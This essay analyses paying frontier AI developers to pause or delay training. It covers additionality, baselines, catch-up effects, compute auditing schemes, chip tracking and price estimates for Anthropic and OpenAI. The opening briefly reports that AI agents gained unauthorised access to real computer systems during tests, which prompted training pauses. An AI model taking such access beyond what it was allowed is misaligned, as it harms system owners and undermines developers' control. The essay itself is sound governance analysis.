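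In late July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside tests. For several weeks afterwards, it paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for unreleased models. It had resumed most reinforcement learning by the end of August. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that only two leading labs had revealed a training pause by early September.

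In the next delay, Anthropic postponed pretraining its upcoming model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed this on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), a sequel to his September essay calling for slower progress. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei could extend it if the company's progress by January was unsatisfactory.

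Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei suggested that a law might initially require 60 to 90 days. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable".

### How much restraint came free

Suppose that on 1 July 2026 a buyer had offered OpenAI a fixed sum for each week through the end of the year in which it did no reinforcement learning on its latest models. The August pause lasted two weeks, and the second lasted about four if measured from OpenAI's announcement of the pause to its announcement of the restart. OpenAI would have been paid for about six weeks without changing its plans. That total is somewhat too high, because the August pause covered only models intended for deployment.

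A buyer could have foreseen part of this from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal safety policy. The framework had committed the company to pausing development when a model reached the "critical" level, according to Fortune (2026). Paying OpenAI to keep that commitment would have changed nothing unless the company would otherwise have broken it.

But written policies are an unreliable baseline for what developers would do without payment. After February, Anthropic's policy contained no unilateral commitment to pause, yet the company paused some training that summer and delayed more in November. And if buyers refused to pay for restraint that a developer had already promised, developers would have a reason to promise less. Nothing suggests that this was Anthropic's motive in February, since there was no buyer at the time.

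Some restraint may be profitable without outside payment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed its shares less than two weeks before announcing the November delay, and that they rose about 7% when trading opened after the announcement. A 7% rise adds $70 billion to the value of a company worth a trillion dollars, which would make a payment from a buyer unnecessary. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors were also reacting to the rest of Amodei's essay and to weekend rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption.

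### Safety pauses and troubled runs

Outsiders have trouble telling why a developer has stopped training. Liu (2026) reports in Yicai's *OpenAI Suspends Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks* that, after OpenAI's August announcement, some online commenters suggested labs might start using safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. OpenAI was also under financial pressure, as its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second. Neither fact shows that OpenAI's explanation was false, and its detailed account of the security work makes it more credible. But a developer that could no longer afford its largest run could have made a similar announcement.

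Readers raised the same doubt about Anthropic in the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). One asked whether the company had finished pretraining a generation of models and was moving its chips to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. A third pointed to sacrifices Anthropic had made alongside the delay, including moving researchers from capabilities to safety. According to Nolan, the company was moving more than 100 employees, some of them senior leaders, in addition to dozens it had already moved. Reassigning that many people is a bigger sacrifice than postponing a date, though outsiders can't easily check it either.

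The disclosures also came late. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused some of its training after the July incidents. A buyer negotiating in mid-August could have paid for restraint that Anthropic had already decided on.

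The developer stopped without payment, so the weeks already spent idle are not additional, whether it was worried about safety or short of money. Its reason for stopping does affect how much of a paid extension would be additional. Suppose a developer that stopped to fix its security has a 90% chance of restarting next month if no one pays it, while one with a failing run has a 30% chance. A buyer that believes the security explanation expects 90% of an extra month's pause to be additional. If it considers the two explanations equally likely, it should expect only 60%, which raises the price of an additional month by half.

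Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that circumstances sometimes dictate Anthropic's decisions in ways that are not obvious. Both companies agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation group, review the summer's incidents. But learning why a model misbehaved does not show which training runs the company would otherwise have started.

### Announced plans as a baseline

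Very little is publicly known about the training runs that OpenAI and Anthropic put off. OpenAI called one of them its largest planned reinforcement-learning run but did not publish its size or intended start date. Amodei gave Anthropic's November start date only in an essay announcing that the company had missed it. A buyer that relied on such statements would let the seller describe the baseline after the run had already been postponed.

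A contract that paid for each cancelled run would have paid OpenAI for abandoning the September run, although OpenAI was going to replace it with another. Under a contract based on release dates, a buyer who watched only the next release could have missed a real delay. In August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release new models soon and said that the pause would affect later releases, according to Liu.

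A buyer would have to adjust even an internal training schedule downward, including one written before anyone mentioned payment, because developers did not know in June which runs they would stop in August. The buyer would have to estimate both what a developer plans to train and how often it abandons its plans.

### Why a longer pause might still be additional

The pauses of 2026 were short and partial. OpenAI continued smaller training runs, and Anthropic stopped only some of its reinforcement learning in the summer. Axios wrote in August that neither company was stopping. Anthropic's delay in November also allowed other research to continue.

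The developers probably would not stop for much longer without payment or a legal requirement. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A chief executive who regards six weeks as a large sacrifice is unlikely to give up a year without payment. Kaplan's explanation for dropping the pause commitments also supports this conclusion. In September, Nolan described the two labs as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers left.

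If OpenAI kept pausing training at its late-2026 rate of six weeks in every 26, it would pause for 12 weeks a year without payment. A contract for a 52-week pause would then buy 40 extra weeks, so 77% of the pause would be additional. That share is much higher than the roughly one-tenth of forest credits that evaluations have found to be real.

However, the estimate is based on one company over half a year. It would be too high if a worse accident or a new law stopped training for longer. It would also be too high under adverse selection, if the developer most willing to sell a year-long pause was one whose next training run was already in trouble.

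A buyer could account for the weeks when a developer would not have trained anyway by setting a deductible, a number of idle weeks it does not pay for. At $250 million a week, paying for all 52 weeks would cost $13 billion. Leaving the first 12 unpaid would reduce this to $10 billion, and the developer should still accept if that covers the cost of the other 40. Paying for every idle week would also encourage developers to describe ordinary gaps between runs as safety pauses.

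Except for Anthropic's November delay, developers' unpaid pauses followed incidents or warning signs in their own models. A payment might therefore achieve more in a quiet period, when developers have fewer reasons of their own to slow down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan in September, wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of ad hoc decisions. A published schedule of pauses would also help a buyer by showing which weeks it did not need to pay for.

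### How a delayed run catches up

A developer that keeps adding chips during a pause makes up part of the delay afterwards, as in Gan's scenario. Its researchers also keep finding methods that achieve the same result with less compute. Staff can collect data, prepare practice tasks and do smaller experiments, so the large run goes more smoothly.

A hypothetical developer is about to start a training run that needs 600 units of compute. Its chips supply 100 units a month, so the run will take six months. Testing and refinement will take another two, so the model will be ready in month 8. A buyer then pays the developer to wait six months before starting. By the end of the pause, the developer has 50% more chips, better methods have reduced the compute needed to 450 units, and preparation has shortened testing and refinement to one month. The run now takes three months and the model is ready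 in month 10, so the six-month pause delays it by two months.

How much of the delay survives depends on what the contract allows in the meantime.

| What continues during the pause | Length of the run | Model ready | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 months | Month 14 | 6 months |
| Research and preparation | 4.5 months | Month 11.5 | 3.5 months |
| Research, preparation and chip deliveries | 3 months | Month 10 | 2 months |

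The first row is hard to achieve. A paused developer could still read its rivals' papers, and its researchers would keep thinking about the next run. The developer can also catch up on the model after the postponed one. If the chips for that later model arrive on the original date, the developer may start training it on time, or skip the postponed model and use all its chips for the later, bigger one.

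Some interruptions set a developer back by more than the time it spends idle. When OpenAI replaced its September run with a new one, it also lost the training already done in the old run. But a buyer should not count on such a loss, since a developer that knew a paid pause was coming could save its progress and resume from there.

In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The model shows much larger effects from waiting periods that apply throughout the time when AI systems take over AI research.

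| Waiting period before using a new model for AI research | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of wide ranges, and the 60–90-day figures rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The comparison is still useful because a developer can make up for one late start, whereas a waiting period applies again to each new model and slows developers' use of one model to help build the next.

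If a buyer had paid $1 billion for Anthropic's six-week delay, the apparent price would have been about $24 million a day. If two and a half days of that delay lasted, the price would have been $400 million per day of lasting delay, even if the whole pause was additional. This is consistent with Amodei's description of six weeks as substantial, because he was comparing the delay with Anthropic's lead over its rivals, whereas Lifland was estimating when dangerous AI would arrive from any developer.

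Permanent safety requirements can slow training more than a pause does. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed for the inference it covers. Inference means running a model, which is also a large part of reinforcement learning. A six-month training run made up entirely of monitored inference would therefore take 7.2 months on the same chips. Each such run would take about five weeks longer for as long as OpenAI kept the requirement, though more efficient monitoring could reduce the delay.

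### When a delay is worth buying

A delay is worth paying for if people use the time to make the model safer and the developer would not have waited anyway. Suppose releasing a model now has a 5% chance of causing $200 billion in damage, and two more months of security work would lower that chance to 3%. The delay is then worth up to $4 billion to a buyer who would bear all the damage. If the developer was already going to wait for the security work, as Anthropic decided to do in November, the buyer gains nothing by paying.

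The buyer should base this calculation on the delay that remains after the developer catches up. In the worked example, a six-month pause gives safety researchers only two extra months before the model is ready. They may still get more than two months of extra work done if the developer lends them staff and chips that the large run would have used. OpenAI, for instance, gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved its research to more secure systems. A contract could require this, so the buyer would get some extra safety work even if the developer later made up all the lost time.

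Delay can also be valuable when it moves the end of a training run past a fixed date. If a regulator will begin inspecting new models in March, delaying a model's completion from February to April brings it under inspection. Delays also tend to last better when they come shortly before the dangerous model, since a developer delayed two generations earlier has plenty of time to catch up. But a buyer may not know which generation will be dangerous.

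Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much a short delay could achieve. Amodei believes that careful choices can make the risks very small, and that AI systems will be among the best tools for defending against dangerous AI. A few well-used months could then help a great deal, although a pause would also postpone any safety work that needs the next model. Lifland doubts that developers are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI doing much of the research. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He still favours an immediate pause, because it would give more time and signal to China that the United States was serious about negotiating. On that view, a buyer should pay for a few months' delay only if governments will use the time to seek a much longer slowdown.

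## Measuring and auditing training that did not happen

A buyer that has paid a developer to delay training must check that the developer kept its promise. Buyers of forest conservation have an easier task, because satellite images show whether the forest is still standing.

### Satellites, ground plots and fees

Landsat satellites record forests in squares 30 metres across, and their images are free. Software compares images from different years and flags the squares that have lost their trees. Critics of the 2023 study pointed out that this method is less reliable in dry forest. It is also less reliable where clouds hide the ground for months, or where loggers take a few valuable trees and leave the rest of the canopy intact.

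Ordinary satellite images don't show how much carbon the trees hold, so crews measure trunks in sample plots and use standard formulas to convert the measurements into tonnes of carbon. Suppose a forest holds an average of 150 tonnes of carbon per hectare, with a standard deviation of 60 tonnes between plots. With 36 plots, the margin of error on the average is about 20 tonnes, or 13%. Halving that margin takes four times as many plots, or 144, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of plots.

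The cost of monitoring therefore depends heavily on how much precision the buyer wants. *An assessment of monitoring requirements and costs of 'Reduced Emissions from Deforestation and Degradation'* (Böttcher and colleagues, 2009) puts it between $0.50 and $550 per square kilometre, or half a cent to $5.50 a hectare, with lower costs per hectare for larger areas. The highest figure is about a fifth of the $28 a hectare that owners received in the Ugandan trial.

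Certification adds fees for an auditor and a registry. If an audit costs $50,000 and a small project sells 50,000 credits at $5 each, the audit takes a fifth of its revenue. The same audit would take 1% of the revenue of a project that sells a million credits. In Uganda, where the charity dealt with many small owners, administration cost more than the payments. Contracts with a few AI developers would be worth billions, so the buyer could afford a far more thorough audit.

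### Auditors chosen by the seller

Forest projects usually choose and pay their own auditors, who may lose future work if they report problems. The same arrangement failed at the Russian chemical plants that sold carbon credits.

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013), a field experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but 59% actually did.

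The researchers randomly chose a group of plants, assigned auditors to them by lottery, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together.

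AI companies have begun to let in outside evaluators, but mainly to assess risk, not to measure compute. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Anthropic regards information about compute and training as commercially sensitive, so it gives evaluators access and has them publish their conclusions. A buyer paying a developer not to train would probably also have to trust the auditor's conclusions without seeing the records.

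Six employees of METR, the non-profit reviewing the summer's incidents, now work in Anthropic's offices with the company's equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings from their reports, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

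OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but considers the arrangement weaker than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

A buyer could copy most of the Gujarat reforms by paying a fixed fee into a fund before the audit and hiring a second team to repeat part of the work. Assigning auditors by lottery would achieve less, since few organisations have the expertise and their staff often know people at the developers. The buyer should not hire the auditor directly, because a government that wants to announce a successful pause may be as keen on a favourable report as the developer is.

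### What an auditor would have to establish

A United Nations brief (2025) includes the amount and allocation of compute in its list of what people can verify about AI development now or soon. Engineers can measure a chip's speed and memory, and only a few companies have enough compute for frontier work.

The auditor would first need to know the total compute the developer controls. Counting the chips it owns is not enough, because some developers rent most of their chips and others share a parent company's supply. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates each developer's use from outside, subtracting chips that a parent company rents to others, such as those Google rents to Anthropic. An auditor inside the company could check such estimates against purchase records, leases and electricity bills.

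The next task is to find out what the chips were used for. Showing that one planned run never took place would not be enough, because Epoch AI found that final training runs account for only a small share of research spending on compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest goes to experiments and other development work, which can continue if a contract covers only the final run. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) calls the result a "software overhang", a build-up that could cause a sudden burst of progress once training resumes.

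Finally, the auditor has to establish that the developer did not use compute elsewhere. This is the hardest of the three tasks because the records belong to other companies. According to Epoch AI, most AI compute probably lies outside frontier AI, so the developer's own data centres are only a small part of the places where it could train. Cloud companies could help by confirming what compute they rented to whom. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that these companies should have legal obligations connected with AI development, which would help governments verify that developers follow the rules. A private buyer could include a right to such confirmations in its contract with the developer, but it could not compel a cloud company that had not signed an agreement.

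An auditor can confirm that a particular forest is standing by examining that forest, but might have to search the rest of the world to confirm that a developer had not trained a model. Training also leaves no trace in the air, unlike CFC-11.

### Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures

The most detailed plan for such an audit is Larsen and Dean's Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures (VCAD), published in November 2026.

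The company starts by logging everything its chips do, measured in chip-hours. For a research job, the log records who owns the job, when it ran, which chips, code and data it used, and which other jobs or AI agents it started. For a customer's request, the log records the account, the model, the amount of text processed and whether the result feeds into training. The company also keeps the transcript, unless it has agreed not to store the customer's data.

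The company then converts its different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. It publishes its conversion ratios, which involve some judgement because a chip that is three times as fast as an H100 at one task may be only twice as fast at another. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that do not. The company also estimates how much compute sat idle because chips were kept as spares, equipment broke down or racks had only just been delivered.

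Every two weeks or so, the company publishes the share of compute that went to each use, together with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects it classified as not advancing capabilities. Larsen and Dean want false statements to carry legal consequences. They would start with the safety framework that companies must publish under California's SB 53, and move to financial disclosures or a dedicated law as soon as possible.

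An independent auditor checks the disclosure. These are Larsen and Dean's two examples, before and after a company moves compute away from capability research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer work that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other work for customers | 19% | 51% |
| Research that does not advance capabilities | 4% | 11% |
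| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows together count as capability work, which falls from 66% to 20%.

Larsen and Dean do not think the basic version could verify a slowdown, because a company under pressure to keep advancing would have too much reason to misreport. They estimate that further auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure. No company has tried the full scheme, so this figure is its designers' forecast. They also say that they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

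Regular disclosures would be useful even before anyone offered to pay. If a developer had published two years of audited figures on how it divided its compute, a buyer could use them in setting a baseline.

### A 6% error in a contract

Suppose a developer controls 10 billion chip-hours a year, roughly what 1.1 million chips supply. It normally uses 66% of them for capability work and leaves 7% idle. A buyer offers $2 for every additional chip-hour the developer leaves unused. The developer reports cutting capability work to 20% and leaving the difference idle, raising idle compute to 53%.

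The buyer first subtracts the 7% of chip-hours that would have been idle anyway. Otherwise it would pay $1.4 billion a year for breakdowns and spare chips. The remaining 46 percentage points come to 4.6 billion chip-hours, for which it owes $9.2 billion.

Now suppose the 6% error means six percentage points of the developer's total compute, all in the developer's favour. Capability work actually used 26%, so the developer left only 4 billion additional chip-hours unused. The buyer paid $1.2 billion for compute that the developer used, so each additional chip-hour left unused cost the buyer $2.30.

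The same error does much more damage to a smaller contract.

| Reported cut in capability work | Payment | Real cut | Cost per chip-hour really left unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 points | $9.2 billion | 40 points | $2.30 |
| 20 points | $4 billion | 14 points | $2.86 |
| 10 points | $2 billion | 4 points | $5.00 |

If the 6% error is in percentage points, a contract for a 5-point cut would be worthless, because the whole reduction could be an error. If it is relative to the reported share, capability work reported as 20% would actually be 21.2%, and the buyer would overpay by only $240 million on the largest contract.

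Carbon standards often deduct credits when measurements are uncertain, and a buyer of AI restraint could do the same by paying for 40 points when the developer reports 46. The deduction protects the buyer but underpays an honest developer, which would need $2.30 per chip-hour instead of $2 to earn the same amount. Repeated audits may not average out the error, because the developer gains only from mistakes that overstate its restraint.

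Auditing does not correct an error in the baseline. If the developer would have spent only 50% of its compute on capability work that year, then even with a perfect audit of the remaining 20%, the buyer would still pay for 16 percentage points of restraint that would have happened anyway.

### Where a one-year delay could come from

Larsen and Dean expect a 15% cap to delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. This cap is stricter than their second example, in which capability work still takes 20%. They expect a year to be too short to make advanced AI safe, and would use the time to negotiate a more lasting policy.

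A simple calculation gives a similar figure. A fall from 66% to 15% leaves a developer with less than a quarter of the research compute it would otherwise have had. If its total compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, growth makes up that difference in about 13 months, so the developer always has the research compute it would otherwise have had about 13 months earlier. If compute doubled once a year, the lag would be about 26 months.

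Research also depends on people and on the AI systems that assist them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With labour unchanged, the cap would slow software progress to about 51% of its usual pace, so a year's progress would take a little over 23 months. Progress would probably slow further, because AI systems that do research also run on the capped compute. The developer could respond by hiring more researchers or choosing its experiments more carefully. Both calculations make a delay of about a year plausible, though neither confirms Larsen and Dean's estimate.

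A six-percentage-point error matters more here than it did in the payment. If a developer reports 15% but uses 21%, it has 40% more research compute than the cap allows, and the lag falls from 13 months to 10.

### Telling capability research from safety research

All these figures depend on how the company classifies its work. Larsen and Dean count any compute that improves capabilities, even if it also makes models safer. This includes training, experiments on algorithms and data, producing training data, and using existing models for any of these purposes. They concede that a crisp definition is hard to give, but think the exact boundary matters little as long as none of the company's internal work outside it has a large effect on capabilities.

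A broad definition of capped research protects the buyer but restricts some safety research. For example, work on making a model follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and more useful. Under a 15% cap, this work would have to compete for chips with research that has no safety benefit. A narrower definition would exempt it but give the company a reason to describe more of its research as safety work.

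*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* finds that this overlap also affects when a developer should commit to a safety budget. In its model, a developer loses little by fixing the safety share before anyone knows how productive the research will be, unless safety work also advances capabilities.

A buyer that rewards a larger safety share should also limit capability research. Otherwise, in the same model, the developer can take the extra compute from customers, and every new capability arrives on its original date. The payment can still be worthwhile, since the added safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one scenario, but it buys no delay.

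Random sampling can catch large mistakes in classification. Suppose an auditor examines 30 projects labelled as not advancing capabilities, drawn in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of all compute under that label should be classified as capability research, the sample has a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project. If the share is only 2%, the chance falls to 45%. The auditor must also recognise that the project is misclassified, which takes expert judgement and more than a short description of the work.

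The boundary with customers is easier to draw, since a customer has an account and usually pays. But a developer may later train on conversations between customers and models, so the log has to record whether a request feeds into training. If a customer has asked the developer not to store their data, an auditor cannot read the transcripts and has to rely on less direct evidence.

Other proposals for slowing AI need a similar classification. IFP, an American think tank, proposes incentives for companies to move resources from the riskiest activities to uses such as serving customers once automated AI research passes a danger threshold. Lifland and colleagues' earlier idea of requiring minimum shares of resources for customers and safety research depends on the same categories.

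A waiting period, which bars a company from using its newest models for AI research, does not avoid the problem. The auditor would check which model each job runs, but the company could still use its newest models for other purposes, so the auditor would also have to know whether a job was research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate compute caps as about equal to waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, since a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more lasting effects.

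### Chip tracking and compute thresholds

Proposals for an international halt mostly restrict computations by size rather than purpose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations, so an inspector would not need to decide whether a run counted as safety research.

To enforce this, governments would find existing AI chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, inspections and intelligence work. They would track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because few companies make them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s, each running at half its peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about four years to reach the banned amount of computation.

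At monitored sites, inspectors would check whether chips were training new models or running existing ones. They would need continuous physical access until engineers had developed tamper-resistant mechanisms that could do some of the checking on the chip. Limits on training size would not stop researchers from finding better methods, so the draft also restricts research. Checking compliance with the research restrictions would depend on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, which the draft describes as manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

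Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose combining a chip registry and customer checks with limits built into the hardware. They admit some of these mechanisms are not ready. To keep the compute threshold up to date, they suggest that an expert panel lower it whenever a new model matches the previous best performance with less compute.

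Thresholds can also miss capabilities that a model gains after training. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that reasoning models, which spend more compute on each answer, performed as well on certain tests as ordinary models would have with ten times the training compute. VCAD is less exposed to this weakness because it counts all compute devoted to advancing capabilities, including what a company uses to run its models for research. However, it requires someone to judge what each computing job was for.

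A payment contract would work better with both approaches than with either alone. The buyer could use thresholds to rule out large runs, where a violation is easiest to recognise, and audited shares to limit the research between them. The contract could not reproduce the rest of the treaty. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) stresses that the political prospects of an agreement between countries can depend on how well each can check the others. A contract lets a buyer inspect the seller's sites and records, but not those of a company that refused to sell.

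### What verification would cost

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the cost of auditing a frontier developer's compute. Most of the money would probably go to building the logging system, protecting commercial secrets and employing people able to judge research projects. If 100 auditors cost $500,000 each per year, the total would be $50 million, or about 0.5% of the $9.2 billion contract in the earlier example. That share would be low compared with forest projects, and if the cost were ten times higher, the share would still be about 5%.

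Inadequate verification could cost far more than the audit. The technical tools for checking what chips are doing are not ready, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert. An agreement made today to stop training would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work.

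A buyer that could verify only whether chips were switched off would face the same choice. In the earlier example, it would have to pay for the 93% of compute normally in use, including the chips that serve customers. At $2 a chip-hour, that would cost $18.6 billion a year instead of $9.2 billion, and the developer would also want compensation for lost customers.

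## Price, payers and legal limits

The auditing example assumed a price of $2 per unused chip-hour. A developer would want more if pausing also meant forgoing a better model to sell or losing its lead over rivals. Its price would therefore depend on its finances and on which other developers also pause.

### Two very different sellers

The two companies that paused training in 2026 are worth similar amounts but have very different finances. The figures below come mostly from Dina (2026), *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, and Williams (2026), *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*.

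| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Valuation | $1.4 trillion (share price) | $1.25 trillion (sought from investors) |

OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same period, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026).

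Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The sale in November raised another $81.3 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), or more than $100 billion by Dina's count. A $10 billion payment would therefore make little difference to Anthropic, but it would cover a quarter of OpenAI's expected shortfall for 2027, and OpenAI is struggling to close a $20 billion funding round. This makes OpenAI more likely to accept a flat offer. However, a company short of money is also more likely to have cut its training without being paid.

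### A low estimate

Suppose every leading developer pauses for a year, so none loses its place, and each sells the freed computing time to customers. Suppose also that a year of research is worth to the developer exactly what the compute for it costs. Then

lowest price = research compute bill × (1 − share recovered from customers)

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). If research took two-thirds, it cost about $6 billion, or $12 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first quarter and the third, so this estimate assumes that research spending also triples, to $36 billion in the year of the pause. If revenue from customers covers three-quarters of that, Anthropic would ask for the remaining $9 billion.

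OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, according to accounts that Zitron saw and reported on in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). It expects revenue of about $105 billion in 2027 and a cash shortfall of $40 billion, which implies spending of roughly $145 billion. If research compute takes 40% of that, it will cost $58 billion, a quarter of which is $14.5 billion. The two companies together would ask for $23.5 billion.

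The share recovered from customers is the least certain of these assumptions. Anthropic earned more than $5 of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute for customers. If the freed chips earned anything close to that, the company would make money by pausing and need no payment. But moving all the research chips to serving customers would roughly triple the capacity for them, and Anthropic would have to cut prices to sell it. The Information has also reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. If customers covered only half the cost, the combined price would double to $47 billion.

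### A high estimate

Investors evidently think the research is worth far more than it costs, because they value the companies at over a trillion dollars each. If everyone pauses and all of a developer's profits arrive a year late, the developer loses about 9% of its value at a discount rate of 10%. If it later made up eight of those twelve months, its loss would be only about a third as large, but the buyer would get only a four-month delay.

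A developer that pauses alone could lose much more. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. If a year's pause gave a developer a 50% chance of never returning to the frontier, and never returning halved its value, the expected loss would be 25% of its value.

| Cost of a 12-month pause | Anthropic | OpenAI |
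|---|---|---|
| All pause, customers pay 75% of research compute | $9 billion | $14.5 billion |
| All pause, profits arrive a year late | $127 billion | $114 billion |
| One pauses alone and may lose its position | $350 billion | $313 billion |

Anthropic's highest figure is nearly forty times its lowest. Contracts that take effect only if all the leading developers sign would remove the last row, and removing it is worth far more to a buyer than negotiating a lower price per chip-hour.

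Prices may be lower than those in the middle row. Anthropic has written that it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Its founders control the company through a special class of shares, so they could agree to a price that outside shareholders would reject. The shares also rose when Anthropic announced its six-week delay in November, though that is a poor guide to how investors would react to a year-long delay.

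Long-term chip contracts push the price up. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as committing the company to roughly $800 billion of compute, while *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a lower figure. Williams calculates that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for the compute. If a pause stopped its revenue from growing to that level, Anthropic might ask the buyer to take over some of the contracts, a cost that the low estimate of the price leaves out.

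### Staff who own shares

Many of the people who would have to stop their research own shares in the company. Anthropic's employees could sell only 10% of their shares on the first day of trading (Dina, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, 2026), so the value of the rest still depended on the later share price.

No public figure seems to exist for the total value of Anthropic employees' shares. If employees own 10% of the company and it is worth $1.4 trillion, their shares are worth $140 billion. A 9% fall in the company's value would cost them $12.7 billion, or about $2.4 million on average for each of the 5,300 employees. A 25% fall would cost them an average of $6.6 million each.

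These losses are already part of the two estimates based on share prices, so a buyer should not count them twice. They also matter because employees who expect to lose millions during a pause may leave for a rival that is still training. The buyer could require the developer to spend part of the money on cash bonuses for employees who stay until the pause ends. Covering the 9% loss for 1,000 key researchers with average holdings would cost $2.4 billion and raise Anthropic's low price from $9 billion to $11.4 billion.

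Some employees might stay for other reasons. Nolan notes that Anthropic warns investors that staff, many of whom joined for its safety mission, may leave if they conclude that the company is not living up to its values. A pause could reassure them.

### What a buyer could afford

Norway's payments to Brazil and its maximum pledges to Guyana and Indonesia total about $2.5 billion over more than a decade. Even the low estimate of the price for one year of restraint from two AI companies is more than nine times that, and several times what Germany agreed to pay RWE and LEAG.

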